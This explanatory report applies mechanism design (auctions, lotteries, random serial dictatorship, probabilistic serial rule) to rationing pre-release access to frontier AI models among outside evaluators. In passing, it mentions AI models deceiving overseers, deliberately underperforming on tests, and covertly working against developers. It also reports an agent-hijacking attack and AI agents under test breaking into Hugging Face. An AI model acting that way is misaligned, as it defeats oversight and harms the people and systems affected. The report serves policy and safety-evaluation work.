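# Allocating scarce pre-release access to frontier AI models among outside evaluators without payments

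## Access slots before release: what they are, why they are scarce and who gets them

Pre-release access is permission for an organisation outside an AI company to test a model before its release. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The testers, known as external or third-party evaluators, include non-profit research groups, specialised firms and government institutes. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people in charge of the model. If they find a problem before release, the company can still change the release.

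An access slot is permission for one evaluator to test one unreleased model, at a stated depth and for a stated time. Developers give slots to few organisations and do not sell them. When a scarce good has no price, a committee's judgement, a lottery, a queue or personal connections determine who gets it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how well such allocation rules work when applicants know things about themselves that the person choosing does not.

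### What a slot contains

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time.

Which version of a model an evaluator gets matters because the released version may behave differently from the one tested. Developers save snapshots, known as checkpoints, during training. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its reasoning model o3, according to survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). In a July 2026 example on its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared GPT-5.6 with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints.

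A commercial model is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers may screen its inputs and outputs. A tester who meets a refusal cannot tell whether the model was unable to help or unwilling. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that cybersecurity and biosafety testers of GPT-5 worked with versions with and without safety mitigations. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. That text may be the only place where deliberate underperformance on a test is visible.

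All of this still counts as black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The tester might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word and use it to estimate directly how often a behaviour would occur, whereas a black-box tester has to sample repeatedly. Or the tester might fine-tune the model, training it further on data they choose, to draw out abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box access lets the tester see and change all the internal activations and gradients.

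Information about a model can matter as much to evaluators as access to the model itself. It covers training data, the tools and settings of the deployed system, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees, none of which METR could have obtained by using the model.

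The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators often get much less. Charnock and colleagues found access windows ranging from less than a week to more than 20 business days, and external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week. The same researchers argue that testers with three weeks or less mostly rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks because they lack the time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. A one-week slot is therefore much less than a quarter as useful as a four-week slot, at least for evaluators who must adapt their methods to each new model.

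Charnock and colleagues condense all this into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

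Despite its name, "best practice" is the lowest level. The Code does not specify what its terms require, so the last column is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, which they expect to change over time.

### Why developers ration access

Deeper access is riskier to grant. A tester who sees next-word probabilities can infer details of the model's architecture. A tester with a "helpful-only" version, which refuses nothing, could use it in a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues regard outright leaks as unlikely, but they worry that an evaluator working for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

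Much of the friction arises because trade secrets overlap with safety evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of computing power and training as examples of safety-relevant information that the company will not publish because they are commercially sensitive. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that the same facts can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

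Access slots are also scarce because they take staff time. Employees have to set up the secure environment, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, and the few who know how to do this may have no time for it. Longer access windows occupy them for longer and can delay a launch. The model may also change so much during a window of 20 business days that the version the evaluator tested differs from the one released.

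Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards common in other industries (temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, a dedicated liaison officer) could ease most of these limits. If they are right, the number of slots is partly a choice, unlike the supply of donated kidneys, which is fixed on any given day. The allocation rule can then affect the supply, because a developer that distrusts the rule, or the people it lets in, can offer fewer slots or slots with shallower access.

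The evidence that demand exceeds supply is indirect but consistent. Anthropic is in early discussions with several organisations beyond those it has admitted. Evaluators that already have a slot want deeper access, so that is scarce too.

### Who gets in at present

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and government institutes have had access under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with two of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its team used the time to learn how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the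 time. OpenAI patched the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK AI Security Institute tested model variants with some protections lifted and filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI chose these examples and they are presumably flattering, but they show what a slot can yield.

Access does not have to be tied to a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer shared its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released.

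Terms of access changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge of independent assessment.

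Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. According to Reuters, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third, which combines employee-like access with publication rights similar to those in the second. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is using first-tier access to review what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy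 Accenture, is also working with Anthropic.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their arrangements differ. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

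Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms for any of the four. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, at least one of which is internal-only. They can read raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what it got. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

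Other researchers have made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In both programmes the developer picks its evaluators, and critics question whether evaluators chosen this way are independent.

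### Which way the money flows

Evaluators do not pay for their slots in any of the arrangements described here. Instead, developers offer them money or resources. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors direct payment or help with the cost of using its models. Some decline on principle, and no payment depends on the results. Transluce accepts no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describes developers giving METR non-public access and free computing credits. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much larger commitment, in which Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic adds that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

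"Without payments" can therefore mean two different things. A ban on prices for slots rules out transfers, which are money payments that form part of the rule for deciding who gets in. A ban on funding evaluators would rule out fees and grants that support the work after the choice is made. The first ban does not imply the second. If a developer picks three evaluators by lottery and then pays each the same fee, the allocation is still free of transfers because the money played no part in the choice. But if the developer picks the three that ask for the lowest fee, the fee is a bid, and the slots have a price, paid by the developer rather than the evaluators.

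Funding also matters because a free slot can still cost money to use. If evaluators had to pay for their own computing, a small university group might win a slot but be unable to use it, and would soon stop applying. A rule is wealth-blind when an applicant's money does not affect its chance of getting a slot. In practice, banning prices is not enough to ensure this, and somebody may also have to pay the evaluators' costs.

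### The allocation problem

In a simple example, ten evaluators, A to J, apply for three identical slots, and each can use at most one. Real slots differ, as OpenAI's four assessors show. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to take different parts of the work according to their expertise. The example starts with identical slots because the main difficulty arises even then.

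An evaluation's public value is what it is worth to everyone, chiefly through the risks it finds or rules out before release. Suppose A's evaluation is worth 10, B's 9, C's 8 and so on down to J's 1, in any unit, and that for now these values add up. If the developer knew all ten values, it would choose A, B and C, for a total of 27. Economists call this choice the first-best and judge allocation rules by how close their results come to it.

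A slot also has a private value, meaning its worth to the evaluator that gets it. This might include a publication, a reputation for being trusted by a leading developer, data for later research, or a stronger case to the next funder. Private and public values can rank evaluators differently. If the two rankings were exactly reversed, a rule that gave the slots to whoever valued them most would choose H, I and J, and the public would get 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 instead of 27. The distinction matters because theorists usually score an allocation by the recipients' own values, which makes sense for a flat or a concert ticket, where most of the benefit stays with whoever gets it.

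A third quantity, willingness to pay, is the most an evaluator would pay for a slot, and it cannot exceed what the evaluator has. A university group that values a slot at $100,000 but can raise only $10,000 has a willingness to pay of $10,000.

The developer observes none of this directly. An evaluator knows how much it wants the slot, and often knows better than anyone else how ready its tests are. So the developer needs a mechanism, a rule that turns what applicants report or do into an assignment of slots. The most obvious mechanism, asking applicants to rate their own evaluations, gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose each of ten applicants rates the worth of its evaluation from 1 to 10, and the top three get slots. If everyone is honest, this delivers the first-best assignment. But D, whose honest rating is 7, comes fourth. By writing 10 instead, D ties with A and pushes out C.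 Once the other applicants work this out too, they all write 10, and the developer learns nothing from the ratings.

A mechanism is strategyproof if no applicant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The rule above is not strategyproof, and a better questionnaire would not make it so. If the other nine reports are fixed, an evaluator that reports *r* has some chance *p*(*r*) of getting a slot. If the slot has private value *v* to that evaluator, its expected gain is *v* × *p*(*r*). For any *v* above zero, the gain is greatest when *p*(*r*) is greatest, so an evaluator that barely wants the slot will send in the same report as one that is desperate for it. A mechanism can be strategyproof here only if *p* is the same for every report, which means that an evaluator's own claims cannot affect its chance. But the first-best requires that chance to depend on what the evaluator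 knows about itself.

Published discussion of evaluator access has mostly concerned questions other than how to choose among applicants. Charnock and colleagues classify kinds of access, and the companies' and evaluators' announcements set out terms for organisations that already have access. None of these sources applies mechanism design to the choice among applicants, though such work may exist elsewhere. The formal results relevant to that choice come largely from research on other goods, and whether they apply here depends on how well their assumptions fit evaluator access.

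The short proof above assumes that making a report takes no time or effort, that nobody can check it, that no money changes hands and that there will never be another slot to apply for. A developer can relax each of these assumptions. It might charge for the slot, require time or effort to apply, have reviewers examine the applicant's record, or make a slot today count against the applicant's chances at the next release.

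## The case for charging for access

An evaluator can exaggerate its interest on a questionnaire without penalty, but if it exaggerates in an auction, it may end up paying for a slot it barely wants. This is why economists usually start with a price when they want a scarce good to reach the people who value it most.

In the earlier example of ten evaluators, A to J, suppose each one's private value for a slot equals the public value of its evaluation, from 10 for A down to 1 for J. If J won a slot in a lottery and A did not, A could offer J 5 for it and both would be better off. A trade like this is possible whenever A, B or C is passed over. *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli, 2013) shows more generally that, under standard assumptions, efficiency requires the goods to go to those willing to pay the most, and the seller has to charge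 because it cannot otherwise find out who they are. The US government used the same reasoning for radio spectrum. Vice President Al Gore opened a 1994 auction by saying it would give licences to those who valued them most, according to *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014).

The developer would also learn from the bids whether to offer more slots. If D, the highest losing bidder, bids 7, and supervising a fourth evaluator would take staff time worth 5, a fourth slot is worth opening. A lottery doesn't provide this information, which could matter as much as the choice among applicants because the number of slots is partly up to the developer.

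Nobody appears to have proposed selling slots to evaluators; the public debate about money is over how to pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Miles Brundage, who founded the AI auditing organisation AVERI, has raised the idea of pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free computing credits from six companies. A price for slots is therefore mainly useful as a benchmark for measuring what a developer loses by allocating them another way.

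### How a uniform-price auction works

In a uniform-price auction for three slots, each evaluator submits one sealed bid. The three highest bidders win, and each pays the fourth-highest bid. If every evaluator bids its true value, A, B and C win and pay 7 each, and the slots produce the first-best total of 27. With only one slot, this becomes the second-price auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

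An evaluator that wants only one slot does best by bidding its true value, *v*. Let *t* be the third-highest bid among its nine rivals. The evaluator wins if it bids more than *t*, and it then pays *t*, which is the fourth-highest bid overall. Its bid determines whether it wins, but not the price it pays. Winning is worth *v* − *t*, and by bidding *v* it wins whenever that difference is positive and loses whenever it is negative.

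A bidder can't gain by bidding anything other than its true value, and it may lose. D values a slot at 7 and faces a *t* of 8, so if it bid 9, it would win and pay 8 for something worth 7. C values a slot at 8 and faces a *t* of 7. If it bid 7.5, it would save nothing, and if it bid 6, it would lose a slot worth a profit of 1. None of this depends on why the rivals bid as they do, so the auction is strategyproof.

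Small changes to the rule can spoil this. Mezzetti and Tsetlin (2007), in *On the Lowest-Winning-Bid and the Highest-Losing-Bid Auctions*, point out that sellers in practice usually charge the lowest winning bid. C's own bid of 8 would then set the price, so C would do better to bid just over 7 if it could guess D's bid. Mezzetti and Tsetlin prove that bidding under the two rules becomes similar only as the number of losers grows large.

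An evaluator that wants two slots, perhaps for two separate teams, complicates the auction because its bid for the second slot can raise the price of the first. Ausubel and colleagues analyse an auction of two identical items between two bidders. Each bidder values both items equally, with any value between 0 and 100 equally likely. In one equilibrium, each bids its true value for one item and zero for the other. They take one item each and pay nothing, and the average total value is 100, compared with 133 if both items always went to the bidder who valued them more. The example also has an efficient equilibrium, but that one depends on both bidders wanting the same number of items. Vickrey's own rule for several items solves the problem by charging each winner the rival bids it displaces. A developer could more simply limit each evaluator to one slot.

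### Why free reports cannot replace a price

Now suppose that the developer may not charge. The slots are identical, there is one round, and nobody can check what applicants say. Under a strategyproof rule, as the questionnaire example showed, an evaluator's own claims then cannot affect its chance of a slot. Relaxing the demand does not help. Suppose the truth need only be the best report on average, when everyone else is truthful, and let *x*(*v*) be the average chance of a slot for an evaluator that reports *v*. The rule must still satisfy

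*v* · *x*(*v*) ≥ *v* · *x*(*v*′) for all positive *v* and *v*′.

Cancelling *v*, and then swapping the two values, shows that *x*(*v*) and *x*(*v*′) must be equal.

The result also covers procedures that never ask evaluators how much they value access. Suppose a developer used a long form and two rounds of questions, all of which evaluators could answer without payment or other burden. The developer could replace these by asking each evaluator for its value and filling in the answers that an evaluator with that value would have chosen. The outcome would be the same, and no evaluator would have a reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it means that if no truthful rule can separate high values from low ones, no other procedure free of such burdens can either.

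Payments remove the obstacle. Hartline and Roughgarden, in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, set out the standard formula, which comes from the economist Roger Myerson. Under a truthful rule, an evaluator's chance may rise with its value if its expected payment is

*p*(*v*) = *v* · *x*(*v*) − (the area under *x* between 0 and *v*).

Suppose a developer wants to give evaluators with values below 5 a 20% chance of access and those with higher values a 60% chance. The formula sets an expected payment of 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 2 for the 60% chance and nothing for the 20% chance. An evaluator with a value of 6 expects to gain 6 × 0.6 − 2 = 1.6 if it pays and 1.2 if it does not, so it pays. An evaluator with a value of 4 expects to gain 0.4 if it pays and 0.8 if it does not, so it takes the 20% chance. If the payment must be zero at every value, the formula holds only when *x*, the chance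 of access, is the same at every value.

With a flat *x*, the developer can still give A better odds than J because of something it can see, such as A's past work. But suppose the ten applicants look the same to the developer, and their values are independent draws with the same average. Each applicant then adds its chance of a slot times that average to the expected total, and the ten chances sum to at most three. The expected total is therefore at most three times the average value under any rule with a flat *x*, and a lottery achieves that maximum.

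The proof fails if slots differ in kind. If one evaluator prefers a slot for testing biological risks and another prefers one for testing hacking, the developer can learn something from their choices, because asking for one slot means giving up the other. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, examine several classes of problem in which strategyproof rules work without payments, including exchanging indivisible goods and matching people to one another.

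Allocating slots without payments can also fail when applicants might not want one. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2025) studies goods that are either good or bad for everyone. Each applicant has a private clue about the good's quality and accepts it only if it seems likely to be good. Evaluators could be in this position if they were unsure whether the access on offer was deep enough to justify the work. The person allocating the goods can separate optimists from pessimists without money by making one applicant's chance depend on the other applicants' clues. But the best such rule turns away the most pessimistic applicants, even in some cases where every applicant would have accepted, whereas the best rule with payments excludes nobody.

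### What a lottery loses

The advantage of an auction over a lottery depends on how unequal the evaluators' values are. Suppose ten evaluators apply for three slots, and their values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Ten random points divide that interval into eleven gaps with the same average length, so the three highest values average 10/11, 9/11 and 8/11. The auction gives the slots to the evaluators with those values, for an expected total of 27/11, or about 2.45. Lottery winners have an average value of ½, for an expected total of 1.5, or 61% of the auction's total. With more applicants for the three slots, that share falls towards a half but never below it.

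The loss can be much larger. If ten evaluators compete for one slot, and one values it at 100 while the other nine value it at 1, the auction yields a value of 100 and the lottery yields 10.9 on average. Hartline and Roughgarden show that a lottery for *k* slots among *n* applicants always achieves at least *k*/*n* of the highest possible value, which is a tenth in this example, and that no rule without payments can guarantee much more.

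| Slots and values | Auction | Lottery | Lottery as a share of auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three slots; values 10, 9, 8 … 1 | 27 | 16.5 | 61% |
| Three slots; ten values spread evenly at random over 0 to 1 | 2.45 | 1.5 | 61% |
| Three slots; three values of 100, seven of 1 | 300 | 92.1 | 31% |
| One slot; one value of 100, nine of 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 11% |

We don't know which row best describes evaluators. If most competent testers are about equally likely to find a serious problem, the values are close together and a lottery loses little. If only one group has the tools to detect a particular danger, the last row is a better description. But a developer would often know which group that was, because a hundredfold difference in value is hard to hide. The proof covers only differences that applicants can hide.

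None of these totals includes payments, since the evaluators lose exactly what the developer gains. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the fourth-highest value averages 7/11, so the three winners together pay about 1.91. Adding that sum to the 2.45 would count it twice. The auction is more efficient only because it gives the slots to evaluators who value them more.

But the payments affect who benefits. After paying, the winners keep a total of only 6/11, or about 0.55, whereas the lottery would give evaluators 1.5. Evaluators as a group would be better off with the lottery unless the developer returned the money without rewarding particular bids. An efficient auction could therefore leave small non-profits poorer and a large AI company richer.

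### When evaluators bid for a fee

Developers already pay many evaluators, so a reverse auction would fit present practice better. Each evaluator bids the lowest fee it would accept. The developer hires the three lowest bidders and pays each of them the fourth-lowest bid. If the four lowest bids are $100,000, $120,000, $150,000 and $180,000, the three winners receive $180,000 each. As before, bidding the true minimum is optimal because an evaluator's bid affects whether it gets the work but not how much it earns. The winners' costs total $370,000 and the developer pays $540,000, so the remaining $170,000 is a transfer to the evaluators.

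Hiring the cheapest evaluators can be inefficient when evaluations differ in quality. An evaluator may be cheap because it runs public benchmarks instead of building new tests, or because it employs less experienced people. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2022) gives an example with two suppliers whose costs, *c*, are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The work is worth 4*c* − 2*c*² to the buyer, so costlier suppliers do better work. A supplier with a cost of 0.2 produces something worth 0.72, a net gain of 0.52. One with a cost of 0.8 produces something worth 1.92, a net gain of 1.12. An ordinary reverse auction always picks the cheaper supplier, even when, as here, the costlier one would produce a larger net gain.

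Lopomo and colleagues' remedy is a floor price, below which suppliers may not bid. If both bid the floor, the buyer chooses between them at random and pays the floor price. In their example, the buyer's surplus is about 0.33 under either an ordinary auction or a random choice, and about 0.37 with a floor of 0.75. Random choice produces the highest total surplus, which includes the suppliers' profits, at about 0.83 against 0.67 for the ordinary auction. The buyer prefers some price competition because it saves money, but that money comes from the suppliers' profits and adds nothing to total surplus. So a lottery can beat a price when the lowest bidders are the worst, although a price beats a lottery when the highest bidders are the best evaluators.

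The buyer can also drop the auction. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) cites Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent's 1995 result that a buyer who cannot observe or verify quality may do best to make suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time. Developers that privately approach chosen evaluators do something similar, though nothing suggests that they took the idea from auction theory.

Evidence from government purchasing shows that the worry about quality is realistic. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) examined US defence contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. It compared contracts on either side of $25,000, the expected value above which agencies had to advertise on a central website. Advertising brought in about 60% more bids and cut prices by 6%, but it also raised the probability of cost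 overruns by 7% and of delays by 8%. These problems occurred mainly in services and complex work, and they arose more because different firms won than because the same firms behaved differently. Testing an unreleased AI model is a complex service that is hard to specify in advance, so it resembles the contracts for which open price competition worked worst.

*Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2014) found that Italian public bodies lost at least half of what they saved through lowest-price auctions when they later renegotiated the contracts. But *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) found that when one buyer began scoring suppliers on past performance as well as price, compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90% of audited items, at virtually no extra cost. That buyer could inspect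 the work, whereas a developer would find it harder to score an evaluator that reported no danger, because it might never learn whether the evaluator had missed one.

### What the case assumes

The case for selling slots to the highest bidders assumes that evaluators can afford to bid what a slot is worth to them, and that a slot is worth as much to the evaluator as to the public. A university group with little money can't bid that much, and an evaluator that mainly wants publicity may value a slot more than the public benefits from it.

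The case for charging also assumes that no bidder has a conflict of interest. In an open auction, the highest bid might come from an investor or from a rival developer that wanted an early look at the model. The developer could admit only approved evaluators to the bidding, but the approval process would then largely determine who gets access.

If developers pay evaluators instead of charging them for access, the evaluators may go easy on them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with financial auditing, where research has found that such incentives bias auditors towards what managers want to hear. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. For AI, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519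 evaluations cited in 75 published reports on frontier models. Developers had done 68% of them in-house, and some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

A reverse auction would meet one common standard of independence because it fixes the fee before testing starts. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also ask that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, which an auction would not ensure. An evaluator paid a fixed fee could also still hope to be hired again.

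An auction does protect critics better than a developer's free choice, though, because a developer that must accept the lowest bids cannot drop an evaluator for having written a critical report. Evidence from procurement suggests that bids should also be scored on quality, but that would let the developer punish critics again unless someone else did the scoring.

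## The case for equal chances

In a lottery, the developer lists the eligible applicants and draws as many names as it has slots, so it needs no bids or quality scores. Wealth doesn't affect an applicant's chance of being drawn, and, as in an auction, the developer can't drop an evaluator over a critical report.

Nobody appears to have proposed a lottery for access to unreleased models, so the arguments for one come from work on other goods. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) starts with indivisible goods, such as public housing and daycare places. If the people who miss out get no money in compensation, treating applicants equally means giving them equal chances. A developer with three indivisible access slots and ten evaluators could give each evaluator a 30% chance.

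This argument applies only when applicants have equal claims. If a developer can already see that A's tests are far better than J's, it has a reason to treat them differently, though it could still hold a draw among all applicants who meet a quality bar.

A lottery also makes lobbying pointless. When a developer's staff choose the evaluators, candidates can improve their chances by getting to know the staff and writing reports they like. OpenMined's *Building a Framework for External Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models* calls for evaluators to be selected and paid independently of developers. A lottery makes selection independent if the developer does not also control the list of entrants.

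Equal chances also help newcomers. Past access is probably one of the best credentials for getting more, and METR is in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded programmes. If a developer draws three names out of ten at each release, a newcomer has a 76% chance of getting at least one slot over four releases. But an evaluator that tested the last model has only a 30% chance of testing the next one, and much of what it learned about the developer's systems may go unused.

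Finally, a lottery takes little work because evaluators don't have to write proposals and nobody has to review them. But easy entry attracts applicants who barely want a slot, and an organisation could enter several times through affiliates. Somebody still has to check who is eligible.

### Letting evaluators choose in a random order

When slots are identical, a lottery uses none of what evaluators know about their own needs. But real slots differ in the model, the week and the depth of access, so a developer can learn something about those needs from how evaluators rank the slots.

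The usual way to use rankings is random serial dictatorship, also called random priority. Each evaluator ranks the slots it would accept. The developer puts the evaluators in a random order and gives the first one its favourite slot. The next gets its favourite among those left, and so on until the slots or the evaluators run out. Universities assign dormitory rooms this way, as Amsterdam does secondary school places.

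The rule is strategyproof because an evaluator's ranking affects neither its place in the order nor which slots remain when its turn comes. The ranking only determines which of the remaining slots the evaluator gets, so an honest ranking gets it the one it likes best. Instead of collecting rankings, the developer could let each evaluator choose a slot when its turn comes. Basteck cites a result by Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan that random serial dictatorship is then the only symmetric and efficient rule that is "obviously" strategyproof, meaning that the worst result of an honest choice is at least as good as the best result of a dishonest one. An evaluator therefore need not think about its rivals.

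The outcome is also ex-post efficient, meaning that once the draw is over, evaluators cannot swap slots in a way that helps some and hurts none. The first evaluator to choose has its favourite slot and won't swap it. The second therefore already has the best slot it could get, and the same reasoning applies to each evaluator after it.

Before the draw, however, evaluators might want to trade chances. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) showed this with a four-person example, and *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (Manea, 2009) gives a simpler version. Adapted to evaluators, the simpler version has K, L, M and N applying for four slots. Two slots last four weeks, one for testing biological risks and one for testing hacking. Of the other two, one lasts a week and one lasts three days. K and L rank the slots biology, hacking,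 one week, three days. M and N prefer hacking to biology but otherwise agree.

K chooses first with probability 1/4 and takes biology. It also chooses second with probability 1/4. If M or N went first, which happens two times in three, biology is still free and K takes it. If L went first, K takes hacking. Both four-week slots are gone by the third turn, so K's chance of biology is 1/4 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 5/12, and its chance of hacking is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

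By symmetry, M has a 1/12 chance of biology. K and M would both gain if they swapped K's 1/12 chance of hacking for M's 1/12 chance of biology before the draw. They can't make this trade after the draw, because whenever K or L gets hacking, M and N have no four-week slot to offer in return.

### The probabilistic serial rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial rule removes this waste. It treats each slot as a cake, and the share of the cake an evaluator eats is its chance of getting the slot. From time 0 to time 1, every evaluator eats at a speed that would finish exactly one cake, starting with its favourite. When a cake is gone, the evaluators eating it move to their favourite among the cakes that remain. By time 1, each evaluator's shares add up to one.

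In the example, K and L eat biology while M and N eat hacking, and both cakes are gone at time 1/2. All four then share the one-week slot until time 3/4, followed by the three-day slot.

| K's chance of each slot | Biology | Hacking | One week | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

L has the same chances as K, and M and N have the same chances with biology and hacking swapped. All four evaluators are better off under the serial rule. Three coin tosses would carry out the rule here: one between K and L for biology, one between M and N for hacking, and one between the two losers for the short slots. A standard theorem guarantees that every such table of chances has a draw that produces it.

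The serial rule is ordinally efficient, which means that no other set of chances could raise an evaluator's chance of getting its favourite slot, one of its top two, one of its top three and so on without lowering one of these chances for it or another evaluator. Manea proved that random serial dictatorship almost never meets this standard when there are many different slots and only one of each. He also reports that in Parag Pathak's comparison using New York City school data, about 50% of students were better off under the serial rule and about 6% under random serial dictatorship. The two rules give nearly the same chances when there are many copies of a few kinds of slot. Neither result covers a developer with five or ten slots. In the four-evaluator example, the serial rule only moves a 1/12 chance from each evaluator's second choice to its first, which matters little to a team that can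 test either risk.

The serial rule also prevents envy, meaning that no evaluator would prefer another's chances to its own. Random serial dictatorship can produce envy, even though every evaluator has the same chance of each place in the order. *Random Serial Dictatorship is $\sqrt{2}$-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three evaluators and three slots, slightly simplified here. K and L find slots 1 and 2 about equally good and slot 3 worthless, but K slightly prefers slot 1 and L slightly prefers slot 2. M wants slot 1 or slot 3. K gets a useful slot in four of the six possible orders. L gets slot 2 in five of them, because M competes with K for slot 1 but never wants slot 2. K would therefore prefer L's chances, which it values 5/4 as much as its own. Connor and colleagues prove that this ratio can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. Under the serial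 rule, K and L would each have a 3/4 chance of a useful slot.

But the serial rule is not strategyproof. Suppose K values three slots at 10, 9 and 0. L ranks them in the same order, while M ranks slot 2 first, slot 3 second and slot 1 last. If K reports its true ranking, it gets slot 1 with probability 1/2 and slot 2 with probability 1/6, for an expected value of 6.5. If it instead ranks slot 2 first and slot 1 second, it gets slot 1 with probability 1/4 and slot 2 with probability 1/2, for an expected value of 7. K gains because it eats half of slot 2 before that slot runs out, and L has by then eaten only half of slot 1, so K can share the rest.

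K needs to know the others' rankings to be sure this will work. That would be difficult in a large school system, but frontier evaluators form a small field, and everyone can guess that a biosecurity group such as SecureBio will want the biology slot. However, *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) cites a proof that lying can never raise an applicant's expected value by more than half.

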